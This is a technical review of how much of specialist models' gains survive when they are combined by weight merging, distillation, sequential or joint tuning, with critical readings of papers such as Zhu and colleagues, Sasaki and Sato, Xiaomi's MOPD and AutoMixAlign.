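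The larger model lost most of its improvement in coding and logic. The summed model kept 1.5 of the 5.8 points gained by the coding specialist and one of the six gained by the logic specialist. The logic figure is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues give the summed model's score as 63.0 in one table and 68.0 in another. The higher score would raise the average share of the gains retained from 51% to 65%.

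Merging preserved a larger share of the gains with LoRA than with full tuning. At 1.5 billion parameters, the LoRA specialists improved by 5.8 points, and summing the products of their adapter matrices kept 4.8 of those points, or 83%. That was more than the 4.1 points gained by joint LoRA tuning. TIES matched the specialists' average. But the LoRA specialists had learned less than the fully tuned ones, and their summed model finished below the summed model from full tuning, which gained 6.6 points.

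Supervised training looks far worse than GRPO for merging, since both ways of combining the supervised specialists left the model worse than it started. But the supervised updates were also much larger, with an average length of 7.4 compared with 0.03 for GRPO in an analysis of weight changes. The two methods also used different data and learning rates. Supervised specialists that stayed much closer to the starting model might merge better, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

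Forgetting does not fully explain the collapse under sequential supervised training either. Logic came last, so no later task could have erased it. Yet the smaller model scored 11% on logic, below both its starting score of 31% and the logic specialist's 37%. The earlier stages must have left the model unable to learn logic properly in the last stage.

Sequential GRPO did better than the specialists on average, partly because training on one task helped performance on the others. In single-task LoRA runs, GRPO raised scores on the three untrained tasks by an average of 2.3 points, while supervised training lowered them by 5.1.

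### Repairing the merged model with further training

The last row of the table shows the summed model after Zhu and colleagues trained it again with GRPO, on a sample equal to 5% of the original training data. The retrained model beat the specialists on average at both sizes, although at 7 billion parameters it still trailed the coding specialist by 0.8 points.

The summed model probably recovers quickly because merging makes correct answers less frequent without eliminating them. On most tests, the summed model and the specialist solved nearly the same share of problems when given 16 attempts at each. GRPO also samples 16 answers per prompt in this experiment, so the samples would usually include a correct one to reinforce.

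The comparison with the specialists is less clear because they did not get the extra 5% of training. Zhu and colleagues also do not report a control in which the unmerged starting model gets the same short run, so we can't tell how much of the final score depends on the merged gains.

### Do the tasks really not interfere?

To see what each update contributed, Zhu and colleagues left one task's update at a time out of the summed 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, the omitted task's score fell by 7.1 points and the other scores rose by 0.6. The updates therefore mostly affected their own tasks, but some interference remained. Without the logic update, the coding score rose from 18.4% to 20.3%, closing more than half of the gap to the coding specialist.

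Other combinations interfered more. Zhu and colleagues also trained a specialist for logic games such as Sudoku and mazes. Merging it with the mathematics specialist lowered scores by four points in mathematics and six in games. Merging it with the coding specialist lowered them by 3.3 points in coding and 4.9 in games.

Their explanation for the generally better results of reinforcement learning begins with a useful property of GRPO. For one prompt, let $S_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $k$, and let $\hat A_k$ be its normalised reward. With $G$ responses, the gradient is

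$$g=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_kS_k=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k\,(S_k-\bar S)$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the $S_k$. The two forms are equal because the normalised rewards add up to zero, so anything that all the responses have in common drops out. Suppose a good response has the gradient (10, 1) and a bad one has (10, −1). Their normalised rewards are +1 and −1, so the update is (0, 1). Supervised training on both responses would instead average them to (10, 0), keeping only the shared part.

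From this, Zhu and colleagues prove that the average inner product between two tasks' GRPO gradients cannot exceed $V_iV_j$ in size, where $V_i$ limits how much the gradients differ between responses to the same prompt in task $i$. The corresponding limit for supervised training, $M_iM_j$, is based on the full length of the gradients, which is much larger.

The bound limits the size of the interference but not its direction. If two tasks have the gradients (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0), their inner product is only −0.0001, well within a tight bound. Yet the gradients point in opposite directions, so any small step that helps one task harms the other. Shorter gradients also slow each task's learning, so the harm relative to the benefit may be just as large. Adam rescales gradients, which makes their absolute length even less important.

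In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues analyze the direction of the tasks' gradients by assuming that every gradient is the sum of a large part common to all tasks and a small remainder. The common part cancels under GRPO. If the remainders within a task barely overlap, the cosine between two tasks' gradients is at most about $\gamma G$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the remainders of different tasks overlap and $G$ is the number of responses in a group. With 16 responses, the bound is informative only if $\gamma$ is below 1/16, since no cosine can exceed 1. The result is therefore close to the assumption that the tasks' remainders have little in common. Zhu and colleagues accept that this may not hold for every pair of tasks.

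The same assumption fits poorly with the measurements from supervised training. It predicts cosines near 1 between the gradients of different tasks, but the measured cosines were about 0.1. Some supervised weight changes, such as those for mathematics and coding, pointed in opposite directions. A strong common direction would also give the gradients a positive inner product, which to first order means that training on one task helps the other. It therefore can't by itself explain why supervised training did so much harm.

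The weight changes from GRPO were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.00001, but two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. To show that different tasks use different directions, researchers would also need to compare two runs on the same task. The 7-billion-parameter model made by summing the specialists' weight changes still lost about half of their gain, even though those changes were nearly perpendicular.

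One experiment partly supports the theory. Zhu and colleagues trained the mathematics specialist on more varied responses by raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.8. The specialist kept improving, but the merged model's mathematics score peaked at a temperature of about 0.65 and then fell. More variation raises $V_i$, as the theory requires. But the result also fits the simpler explanation that specialists become harder to merge as they learn more, which Horoi and colleagues found when they trained theirs for longer.

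### Merging models tuned on preference pairs

Sasaki and Sato merged models trained on actual preference data. They trained GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, on the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF, using either DPO or supervised training on the preferred responses. They also paired the helpful half with UltraFeedback. Each time, they summed the two task vectors and multiplied the sum by a coefficient $\alpha$.

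| Task pair | Method | First task, specialist | First task, merged | Second task, specialist | Second task, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | DPO | 0.668 | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Helpful and harmless | Supervised | 0.631 | 0.521 | 0.625 | 0.523 |
| Helpful and UltraFeedback | DPO | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.572 | 0.558 |
| Helpful and UltraFeedback | Supervised | 0.631 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.505 |

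On helpfulness and harmlessness, merging lowered the DPO models' scores by about 0.03 per task and the supervised models' scores by between 0.10 and 0.11. Sasaki and Sato don't define the score, but its values would fit the share of preference pairs that the model ranks correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. If so, the experiment shows that the merged models still rank better responses higher, but not that they write better responses.

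The merged columns may combine scores from different models, because Sasaki and Sato chose $\alpha$ separately for each target task and might have used different values for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who needs one model would have to choose a single $\alpha$, which could lower the score on at least one task.

They also give no score for the starting model, so we can only roughly estimate how much of the gain survived merging. Their options for $\alpha$ included 0, which leaves the starting model unchanged. If that model had scored well above 0.52 on helpfulness, they would probably have chosen $\alpha=0$ for the supervised merge and reported a higher score. If it scored 0.52 or less, the DPO merges kept at least about three-quarters of the specialists' gain in helpfulness. The supervised merges might have kept very little of theirs.

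### Why DPO updates might merge well

Sasaki and Sato attribute the difference to two kinds of sparsity in DPO's updates. One is that few weights change much, because the gradients of tokens shared by the preferred and rejected responses cancel, much as the common part drops out in GRPO.

The other kind concerns the preference pairs. In a simplified model, where small weight changes have a linear effect, the total update is

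$$\Delta\theta=\sum_iA_i\Phi_i,\qquad A_i=\int_0^T\sigma(-m_i)\,dt$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the direction that most increases the model's preference for the better response in pair $i$, and $m_i$ is the current size of that preference relative to the reference model. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m_i)$, which is larger for pairs the model still misorders, so the difficult pairs determine most of the later changes.

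This concentration develops over repeated passes through the data. After one pass, the most influential tenth of the pairs accounted for only 11–12% of the total weight in all four models that Sasaki and Sato tested, barely more than an even share. After three passes, it accounted for 52% in Llama-3-8B and 44% in Mistral-7B. A developer who runs DPO for a single pass would get little benefit from this kind of sparsity.

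The earlier finding that inner products between tasks were 11 to 35 times smaller with DPO also needs careful interpretation. These products depend on the length of $\Phi_i$, whose definition includes the factor $\beta$ for DPO but not for supervised training. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, this factor alone would make DPO's interference look ten times smaller.

Comparing which weights matter most to each task gives better evidence, because rescaling the gradients does not change which weights those are. Sasaki and Sato took the top 1% of weights for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and measured overlap as the number of weights in both lists divided by the number in either. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlap was 11.4% with DPO and 49.3% with supervised training. The better merging results also do not depend on how they scaled $\Phi_i$. But they warn that the cancellation may weaken or vanish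 when the two responses in a pair have no text in common.

### Can DPO merge well but mix badly?

In the BeaverTails experiment described earlier, mixing preferences for helpful and harmless responses in one run hurt DPO more than it hurt supervised training. This is compatible with Sasaki and Sato's result if the mixture contained directly conflicting pairs.

Suppose helpfulness data prefers response 1 to response 2, and harmlessness data prefers response 2 to response 1. Let the two responses' gradients again be (10, 1) and (10, −1). Supervised training on each task's preferred response gives gradients with a cosine of 0.98, because the shared text dominates. DPO subtracts the shared text and leaves exactly opposite gradients, (0, 2) for helpfulness and (0, −2) for harmlessness. The subtraction that separates unrelated tasks therefore also exposes any disagreement over the same pair. The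 two halves of HH-RLHF contain no such reversed pairs, so Sasaki and Sato's experiment would not have revealed this problem.

This explanation is incomplete. Opposite gradients would cancel and leave the model where it started, but the mixed DPO model in the BeaverTails experiment ended below its starting score on toxicity. The differences in learning rate and adapter rank noted earlier may have contributed to the drop.

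*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) also found that supervised training beat DPO on HH-RLHF, using a 350-million-parameter model. But supervised training made two passes through the data and DPO made one, so this is weak evidence about mixing. A better test could use the data split in *PEO* (2025), which sorts BeaverTails pairs by whether the preferred response is more helpful, more harmless or both. Researchers could add conflicting pairs in controlled amounts and compare joint tuning with merging under each training method.

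### Larger models and learned coefficients

Sasaki and Sato cite two studies that found merging preference-tuned models works at least as well as mixing the data. Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) combined safety with general ability, and *Mix Data or Merge Models?* combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A merged model can match a jointly tuned one and still lose some of the gains from separate tuning, because joint tuning may have lost some of them too. In the Janus-Pro experiment, an equal blend of two DPO adapters lost the whole gain in understanding, though this may have been partly because the LoRA factors were averaged.

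*Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) uses "preference" to mean the importance that a user assigns to each task when combining adapters, so the adapters need not have learned from preference pairs.

*CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses preference tuning to improve the merge itself. It starts with five specialists based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for safety, instruction following, mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks. It keeps the largest 10% of each specialist's weight changes and gives each specialist its own coefficient for each of 289 weight tensors, or 1,445 coefficients in total.

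DPO adjusted only the coefficients, using 5,000 preference pairs made without human raters. For each prompt, the preferred response came from the relevant specialist and the rejected one from a simple task-arithmetic merge. The method resembles distillation, since the merged model learns from the specialists' answers, but it can only rescale the specialists' existing weight changes.

The table shows the percentage of the specialists' scores retained. In the full DPO run, Zheng and colleagues tuned all the weights of a merged model.

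| Method | Safety | Instruction following | Mathematics | Coding | Multilingual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 99.2 | 86.9 | 96.1 | 101.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| TIES | 97.9 | 85.2 | 95.8 | 103.4 | 92.4 | 94.9 |
| CoMerge | 103.4 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 100.5 | 96.9 | 99.7 |
| Full DPO | 100.9 | 93.3 | 101.6 | 105.2 | 98.1 | 99.8 |

CoMerge recovered nearly all of the instruction following that task arithmetic had lost. The rejected responses mattered, since training on the specialists' answers alone gave an average of 98.4%, and using the starting model's answers as the rejected responses gave 95.0%. TIES did slightly worse than task arithmetic here, although it had done much better than summing in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

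CoMerge's advantage was smaller on smaller models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it averaged 97.0% over three seeds, compared with 96.5% for the best alternative. On Gemma-2-2b-it, it scored 93.2%, the same as the best alternative. Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less capacity to hold several specialists' changes.

Zheng and colleagues compare the merged models with the specialists but not with the starting model, so readers cannot tell from these figures how much of the specialists' improvement survived. They also describe the specialists only as fine-tuned for their domains, so the experiment does not test whether gains from preference tuning survive a merge.

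## Do specialists' gains survive in developers' unified models?

Several developers now train specialist models and combine them into the one general model they release. Cohere made Command A by merging the specialists' weights. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Zhipu and NVIDIA have adopted distillation, which trains the unified model to imitate the specialists' outputs. Xiaomi publishes the scores needed to compute how much of the specialists' gains the unified model retains on a range of tests, but the other developers mostly describe the process without giving the specialists' scores.

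### How distillation works

In the simplest version, each specialist writes answers to many prompts, and developers then train the unified model on those answers with supervised fine-tuning. The unified model therefore learns only from text that the specialists wrote. If it later makes an algebra mistake that the mathematics specialist never makes, it has had no training example of how to continue from there, and one error can lead to more.

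On-policy distillation avoids this by training the unified model on its own responses. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi uses. The unified model starts from the same checkpoint as the specialists did. It writes a response to, say, a coding prompt, and the training program passes that response to the coding specialist. The specialist writes nothing. It only computes the probability that it would have given to each token, and each token $y_t$ then gets the score

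$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{unified}}(y_t)$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the unified model assigned a token a probability of 0.5, the score is −0.69 when the specialist assigns it 0.25 and +0.41 when the specialist assigns it 0.75. The score is zero when both models assign it the same probability. On average, these updates reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unified model and the specialist. GRPO usually gives every token in a response the same score, so distillation provides much more detailed guidance.

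Distillation trains one model to produce outputs similar to the specialists'. Unlike merging, it doesn't combine their weight changes, so it doesn't matter if two specialists moved the same weight in opposite directions. But distillation needs prompts, computing time and access to every specialist, whereas task arithmetic only requires adding up weight changes. Interference between tasks can also return, as in joint tuning.

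Distillation does not settle conflicts between objectives either. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek writes the training goal as a weighted sum of the divergences from all the specialists. If two specialists scored the same prompt and their weights $w_i$ added up to one, the best unified model would be a geometric average of them:

$$\pi_{\text{unified}}(y)\propto\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

Suppose a safety specialist refuses a request 99% of the time and an equally weighted helpfulness specialist refuses it 30% of the time. The unified model would refuse about 87% of the time, matching neither specialist but landing closer to the more confident one. Developers mostly avoid this by sending each prompt to one specialist, so someone has to decide in advance whether a borderline request is a safety prompt or a helpfulness prompt.

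### Xiaomi's controlled comparison

Ma and colleagues compared distillation with the alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. They trained specialists that raised the average score from 50.0% to 59.2% in mathematics, from 63.4% to 87.0% in instruction following and from 35.8% to 51.2% in software engineering. The table shows the percentage of each gain that the unified models retained.

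| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the unified model's responses | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Joint tuning | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 72 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| Distillation on the specialists' responses | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Sequential tuning | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| Merging by averaging | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |

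The averaged model, which contains a third of each specialist's weight change, kept about a third of the gains. Sequential tuning went from instruction following to mathematics to software. Accuracy in mathematics fell during the software stage, while instruction following, which was trained first, barely declined. Only one order was tested, so it is unclear whether mathematics is more fragile or just came before a more disruptive task.

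On-policy distillation scored highest, but its lead over joint tuning is small. About three-fifths of the lead comes from software, where distillation scored 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified and joint tuning scored 48.8%. The difference is eight problems out of 500, and Ma and colleagues ran each problem once. The evidence that distillation beats averaging is much stronger.

Ma and colleagues also call distillation more sample-efficient. It reached its plateau in instruction following after about 25,000 samples, while joint tuning needed at least 150,000 to come close. But that count excludes the roughly 175,000 samples used to train the specialist. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports GPU-hours for a similar comparison, with five specialists based on a Qwen3 model of four billion parameters. Distillation took 741 GPU-hours and joint tuning took 3,042. Training the specialists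 took another 5,220, so distillation used nearly twice as many GPU-hours as joint tuning in total. It would take less computing than joint tuning for a developer who already has the specialists, or who needs to retrain only one of them.

In a second round, Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the unified model and distilled them again. The unified model kept 0.8 points of the specialists' 1.5-point gain in mathematics and 1.7 points of their 2.7-point gain in instruction following. These shares are much lower than in the first round, though the gains are too small to estimate the shares precisely.

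The specialist also has to resemble the unified model. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that is better at mathematics, the unified model's mathematics average fell to 48.6%, below where it had started. In a variant that compares the models on the specialist's 64 most likely tokens at each position, mathematics accuracy fell below 1%. That unified model still matched the software specialist's accuracy of 51.2%, while its instruction following fell by a few points.

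None of these experiments used preference pairs. The rewards for the three tasks came from checks such as whether an answer was correct or a program passed its tests.

### MiMo-V2-Flash

Xiaomi used the same method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a released model with 309 billion parameters. The scores in the table come from *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), except the IFBench scores, which come from Ma and colleagues. IFBench tests instruction following. For each test, the specialist score is the highest that any specialist achieved.

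| Test | Starting model | Specialist | Unified model | Gain retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113 |
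| IFBench (instructions) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32 |

The unified model did better than the specialist on five of the eight tests. Most of the specialists had improved by only two to six points, so these percentages are imprecise. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Xiaomi's method can also combine the specialists' token scores with ordinary rewards for correct answers. Some of the unified model's improvement beyond the specialists could therefore come from extra reinforcement learning.

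BrowseComp is the clear failure, where the unified model lost more than two-thirds of the specialist's gain. This does not fit the claim in Xiaomi's technical report that distillation "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains". The BrowseComp specialist was the only one in the table trained by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The later article by Ma and colleagues omits this result because it covers only specialists trained by reinforcement learning.

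The tests closest to human preference are the two halves of Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. No specialist beat the starting model on either half, so Xiaomi used the starting model as its own teacher. The score on hard prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1 and the score on creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although distillation from the same model should have left both roughly unchanged. Interference from the other tasks could explain the fall, but Xiaomi reports no run without them. Xiaomi also trained a safety specialist but included no safety test in the comparison, so readers can't tell how much of that specialist's gain survived.

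### Claims without specialist scores

In *Command A* (2025), Cohere says its merged model keeps "close-to-expert" ability in several domains. This describes how close the model's scores are to the experts' scores, not how much of the experts' improvement it keeps. Cohere also notes that training an expert in one skill can damage its other skills, and that merging the expert with the original model can recover much of what it lost.

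DeepSeek has changed its method between releases. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it used specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search, to generate training data for the general model. DeepSeek reports, without giving figures, that models trained on this data were "only marginally below" the specialists and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. The comparison favours the general model because it got additional training after the specialists had finished.

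That additional training was a single stage of joint reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment, which DeepSeek said avoided the forgetting seen in multi-stage training. For DeepSeek-V4, the company replaced this stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists, which it says practically avoids the losses common in joint reinforcement learning and weight merging. The change suggests that DeepSeek found joint training unsatisfactory, but its description of the new stage doesn't report the specialists' scores or compare the new method with the old one.

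DeepSeek and Xiaomi also disagree about how much of the specialist's output to use. DeepSeek compares the specialist and the unified model on every token in the vocabulary, because it found that scoring only the token the unified model wrote gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. Ma and colleagues found that scoring only that token retained 94% of the gains, compared with 91% when they used the specialist's 64 most likely tokens. Their specialists were all closely related to the unified model, which may be why scoring a single token worked.

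Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation from twelve specialists. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, merges five specialists to create the starting point and then distills from the same five. Combining the two methods could help where merging alone keeps most of the gains and distillation only has to recover the rest.

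### Tuning one domain after another

NVIDIA trains its Nemotron-Cascade models with reinforcement learning in one domain after another. Most skills have no separate specialist, so the nearest equivalent is the checkpoint taken just after that skill's stage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained instruction following first and reached 83.13% on IFBench. After all the later stages, including preference tuning, coding and software engineering, the released model scored 82.9%. The loss was evidently very small, but gain retained can't be computed because they don't give the score from before the first stage.

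Yang and colleagues found that some of the reinforcement learning shortened the model's written reasoning, which can reduce its accuracy in mathematics. To restore performance in mathematics, they added a distillation stage partway through training. It used three earlier checkpoints as teachers, and the one for mathematics was the model from before any reinforcement learning. In a run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, which they describe as the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0 in a similar number of steps.

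Zhipu had the same problem with *GLM-5* (2026) and reports that reinforcement learning on one objective after another can gradually erode earlier skills. It made distillation the last stage of training, using the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, and reports that this quickly restores those skills. Its description of this stage doesn't include the teachers' scores.

### Where preference tuning comes

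NVIDIA moved preference tuning to a later stage of training. In the first *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RLHF came before all other reinforcement learning because it made responses less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within the length limit. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, it comes after instruction-following training, joint training on several domains, and distillation. Yang and colleagues moved it because instruction-following training, which uses verifiable rewards, can lower ArenaHard scores, and later RLHF restores them with a negligible effect on instruction following.

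That last finding depends on how they ran RLHF. They trained only on responses that include written reasoning. When they also included responses without it, ArenaHard scores rose slightly further, but instruction following fell so much that the model could not fully recover the earlier gain. They also limited the RLHF stage to about 30 steps and added a Kullback–Leibler penalty to protect other skills. The instruction-following stage had no such penalty.

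Yang and colleagues also come closest to measuring how well gains from preference tuning survive distillation. Their RLHF used rewards from a model that compares pairs of responses.

| Training | Steps | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

If the RLHF run's scores are close to the specialist's, the distilled model kept 99% of the gain in creative writing and more than 100% of the gain on hard prompts. But Yang and colleagues don't say that this run produced the RLHF teacher, and the distilled model may also have learned from other teachers. The released model scored 88.2 and 78.7 after more RLHF and the remaining stages.

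NVIDIA's latest models learn alignment from one of several specialists. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) added distillation from several specialists to a training process that had relied on consecutive stages of reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an alignment specialist supplies 30% of the distillation for the Super model, more than any of the three vision and video specialists.

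The distinction between reward types is less clear in DeepSeek-V4. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek no longer trains a separate reward model on human comparisons. Instead, the language model itself judges responses against written criteria, with only a small number of human annotations. Figures from such a model are therefore weak evidence of what happens to gains learned from ordinary preference pairs.

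### Keeping the adapters separate

Apple keeps its on-device specialisations in separate adapters instead of merging them into one model. In the system Apple described in 2024, phones hold one shared model of about three billion parameters and load a small LoRA adapter for whichever feature is in use, such as summarising or proofreading. Each adapter takes up tens of megabytes, while a full copy of the model would take about six gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Ten adapters of 50 megabytes each would therefore add half a gigabyte, compared with about 60 gigabytes for ten full copies.

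Each feature gets the full benefit of its adapter. Routing is easy because the user has already chosen the feature, whereas a general assistant would need a router. Cohere cites lower memory use as a reason to merge its experts instead of routing each query to one of them, although that saving matters much less with small adapters than with full models.

*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* reports that full tuning on mathematics raised its four-billion-parameter model's average over two competition tests from 51.1% to 55.4%. A LoRA adapter raised the average to 54.3%, about three-quarters of the gain from full tuning. If a router sent the same problems to the science adapter, the score would be 50.9%, and the whole gain would be lost.

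## Which methods reduce the harm?

A developer who needs one model can change how heavily to weight each task's data or each objective, how to combine the gradients, or how many parameters the tasks share. Xin and colleagues showed that poorly tuned baselines can make a new method look better than it is. A fair test therefore compares the method with the best fixed weighting found using the same amount of compute, and with separate models trained for each task.

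### Giving more weight to tasks that lag behind

AutoMixAlign, the method that Corrado and colleagues propose, starts by training a specialist on each task's preference pairs with DPO. It records the specialist's loss on every pair from its own task and uses these losses as targets for the shared model. For a pair $z$ from task $i$, the excess loss is

$$E_i(z)=\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\,0\}$$

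where $\theta$ is the shared model and $\theta_i$ the specialist. Training tries to minimise the largest average excess loss of any task.

Worst-group objectives can keep most of the weight on a group with evenly split preferences, even when its loss cannot fall any further. Subtracting the specialist's loss avoids this because the group's specialist would have the same difficulty, so the excess loss would be close to zero unless the specialist had memorised its training pairs. Once the shared model matches the specialist on a pair, the cut-off at zero stops that pair from changing the model's weights, which limits overfitting.

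At each step, AutoMixAlign raises the weight of tasks with larger average excess losses, using the same exponential rule as the worst-group version of DPO. It then spreads a tenth of the total weight evenly across all tasks, so no task's weight falls to zero.

Tasks can be weighted by reweighting or resampling. Reweighting draws equally from every task and multiplies each task's loss by its weight. Resampling draws more preference pairs from tasks with larger weights, which uses computation better when the weights are very unequal. Corrado and colleagues showed this with one safety task of 10,000 pairs and ten coding tasks that all used the same 250 pairs. In one pass, reweighting drew only about 1,136 safety pairs, and at most 90% of the model's responses were non-toxic. With resampling, almost 100% were non-toxic.

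### What the 9.42% measures

The largest experiment combined three data sets: human votes from Chatbot Arena for helpfulness, CodeUltraFeedback for coding and SafeRLHF for safety. MBPP and HumanEval are programming tests. The specialist row shows the Chatbot Arena model's results on the first two tests, the coding model's on the next two and the safety model's on Toxigen.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Toxigen | Average |
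|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.30 | 8.64 | 49.90 | 50.46 | 51.60 | 39.18 |
| Specialists | 43.44 | 16.05 | 52.16 | 57.32 | 100.00 | 53.79 |
| Joint, pooled data | 38.63 | 11.32 | 50.00 | 54.88 | 99.91 | 50.95 |
| Joint, equal sampling | 47.50 | 11.78 | 27.70 | 37.80 | 99.99 | 44.96 |
| Averaged specialists | 42.70 | 12.28 | 52.16 | 53.66 | 96.70 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 48.43 | 17.77 | 54.32 | 55.49 | 95.91 | 54.38 |
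| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 43.62 | 13.04 | 55.76 | 53.66 | 99.80 | 53.18 |

Corrado and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 9.42%", which is the gap in percentage points between the reweighting version of AutoMixAlign and equal sampling. Equal sampling did badly here because it ruined the model's programming ability. The reweighting version beat training on pooled data by 3.43 points and averaging the specialists' weights by 2.88. On the helpfulness and safety data described at the start, where equal sampling already worked well, the better version of AutoMixAlign beat it by only 0.60 points.

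The reweighting version of AutoMixAlign beat the specialist models on three of the five tests and retained 73% of their gain on HumanEval and 92% on Toxigen. In a separate experiment with only the helpfulness and coding data, both versions of AutoMixAlign matched or improved on the starting score on every test. Pooling the data and sampling equally each lowered the MBPP score by at least 12 points, even though half of the tasks concerned coding.

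Most of the advantage over equal sampling seems to come from stopping at the specialist's loss rather than from changing the task weights. When Corrado and colleagues kept the task weights equal but trained on the excess loss, two runs averaged 52.05 and 52.61, more than seven points above ordinary equal sampling. Those two runs used almost identical procedures but scored 13.90 and 9.69 on AlpacaEval. With one model per method, a difference of a few points on a single test could easily be due to chance.

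Corrado and colleagues also took the average task weights from a resampling run and held them fixed. This lowered the average score only from 54.38 to 54.09 for the reweighting version, but from 53.18 to 50.70 for resampling. The first result resembles the GradNorm experiment, where fixed weights, once found, worked about as well as changing ones. But these runs still used the specialists' losses as targets. They did not search over fixed weights with the ordinary DPO loss, so AutoMixAlign may have little or no advantage over a well-tuned mixture.

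The method's main advantage may be that it saves computation for a developer who would otherwise try three or more mixtures. The specialists together take as many updates as one joint run, so the whole method takes twice as many updates as standard DPO, regardless of the number of tasks.

AutoMixAlign also assumes that one model can match every specialist. If two tasks label the same pair in opposite ways, each specialist can reduce its loss almost to zero, but a shared model that weights the tasks equally can't get below a loss of 0.69 on each. Changing the task weights lowers the loss on one task but raises it on the other.

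### Reducing the weight of conflicting pairs

A task weight applies equally to all of a task's pairs, but conflicts can also arise within a data set. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) study pairs in which the preferred response does worse on a separate criterion, such as length or correctness. In HelpSteer2, for example, the preferred response is longer in 57% of pairs.

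CoDPO estimates before training whether DPO will make the model worse on a given criterion. It adds up the differences in the pairs that favour the criterion and divides them by the total in the pairs that oppose it. Suppose the criterion is brevity, and 43 of 100 pairs prefer a response that is 60 words shorter on average, while 57 prefer one that is 100 words longer. The ratio is (43 × 60)/(57 × 100), or about 0.45. A ratio below 1 predicts harm, so CoDPO reduces the weights of the 57 conflicting pairs until they average 0.45, with the largest cuts for the largest conflicts. It also adjusts the loss during training if the model keeps getting worse on the criterion.

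Liu and Yan report that the estimate correctly indicated whether to intervene in all six domains they tested. In the four domains of their main comparison, CoDPO reduced the decline while largely preserving what plain DPO learned from the preferences. The estimate assumes that conflicting and matching pairs affect the model equally for the same difference in the criterion. It also does not account for why people preferred the longer response, so reducing the pair's weight discards a real preference if they wanted the extra detail.

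### Raising the weight of a neglected objective

COVER, from *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, changes the weights on rewards rather than on data. It uses the covariance law, by which an objective tends to improve when the responses that training reinforces also score well on that objective. For each prompt, COVER computes the covariance between an objective's reward and the strength with which the update reinforces each response. It averages this over prompts and smooths it over steps to get $\bar c_m$. If the result is below a target $c_m^*$, the objective's weight $\lambda_m$ rises:

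$$\log\lambda_m\leftarrow\log\lambda_m+\eta_\lambda\max(c_m^*-\bar c_m,\,0)$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast. A weight never falls, though its share of the total can. COVER needs no separate gradient for each objective, so it adds almost no computation.

Lu and Jiang tested several targets for accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Target | Final weight on accuracy (%) | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
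|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33 | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61 | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
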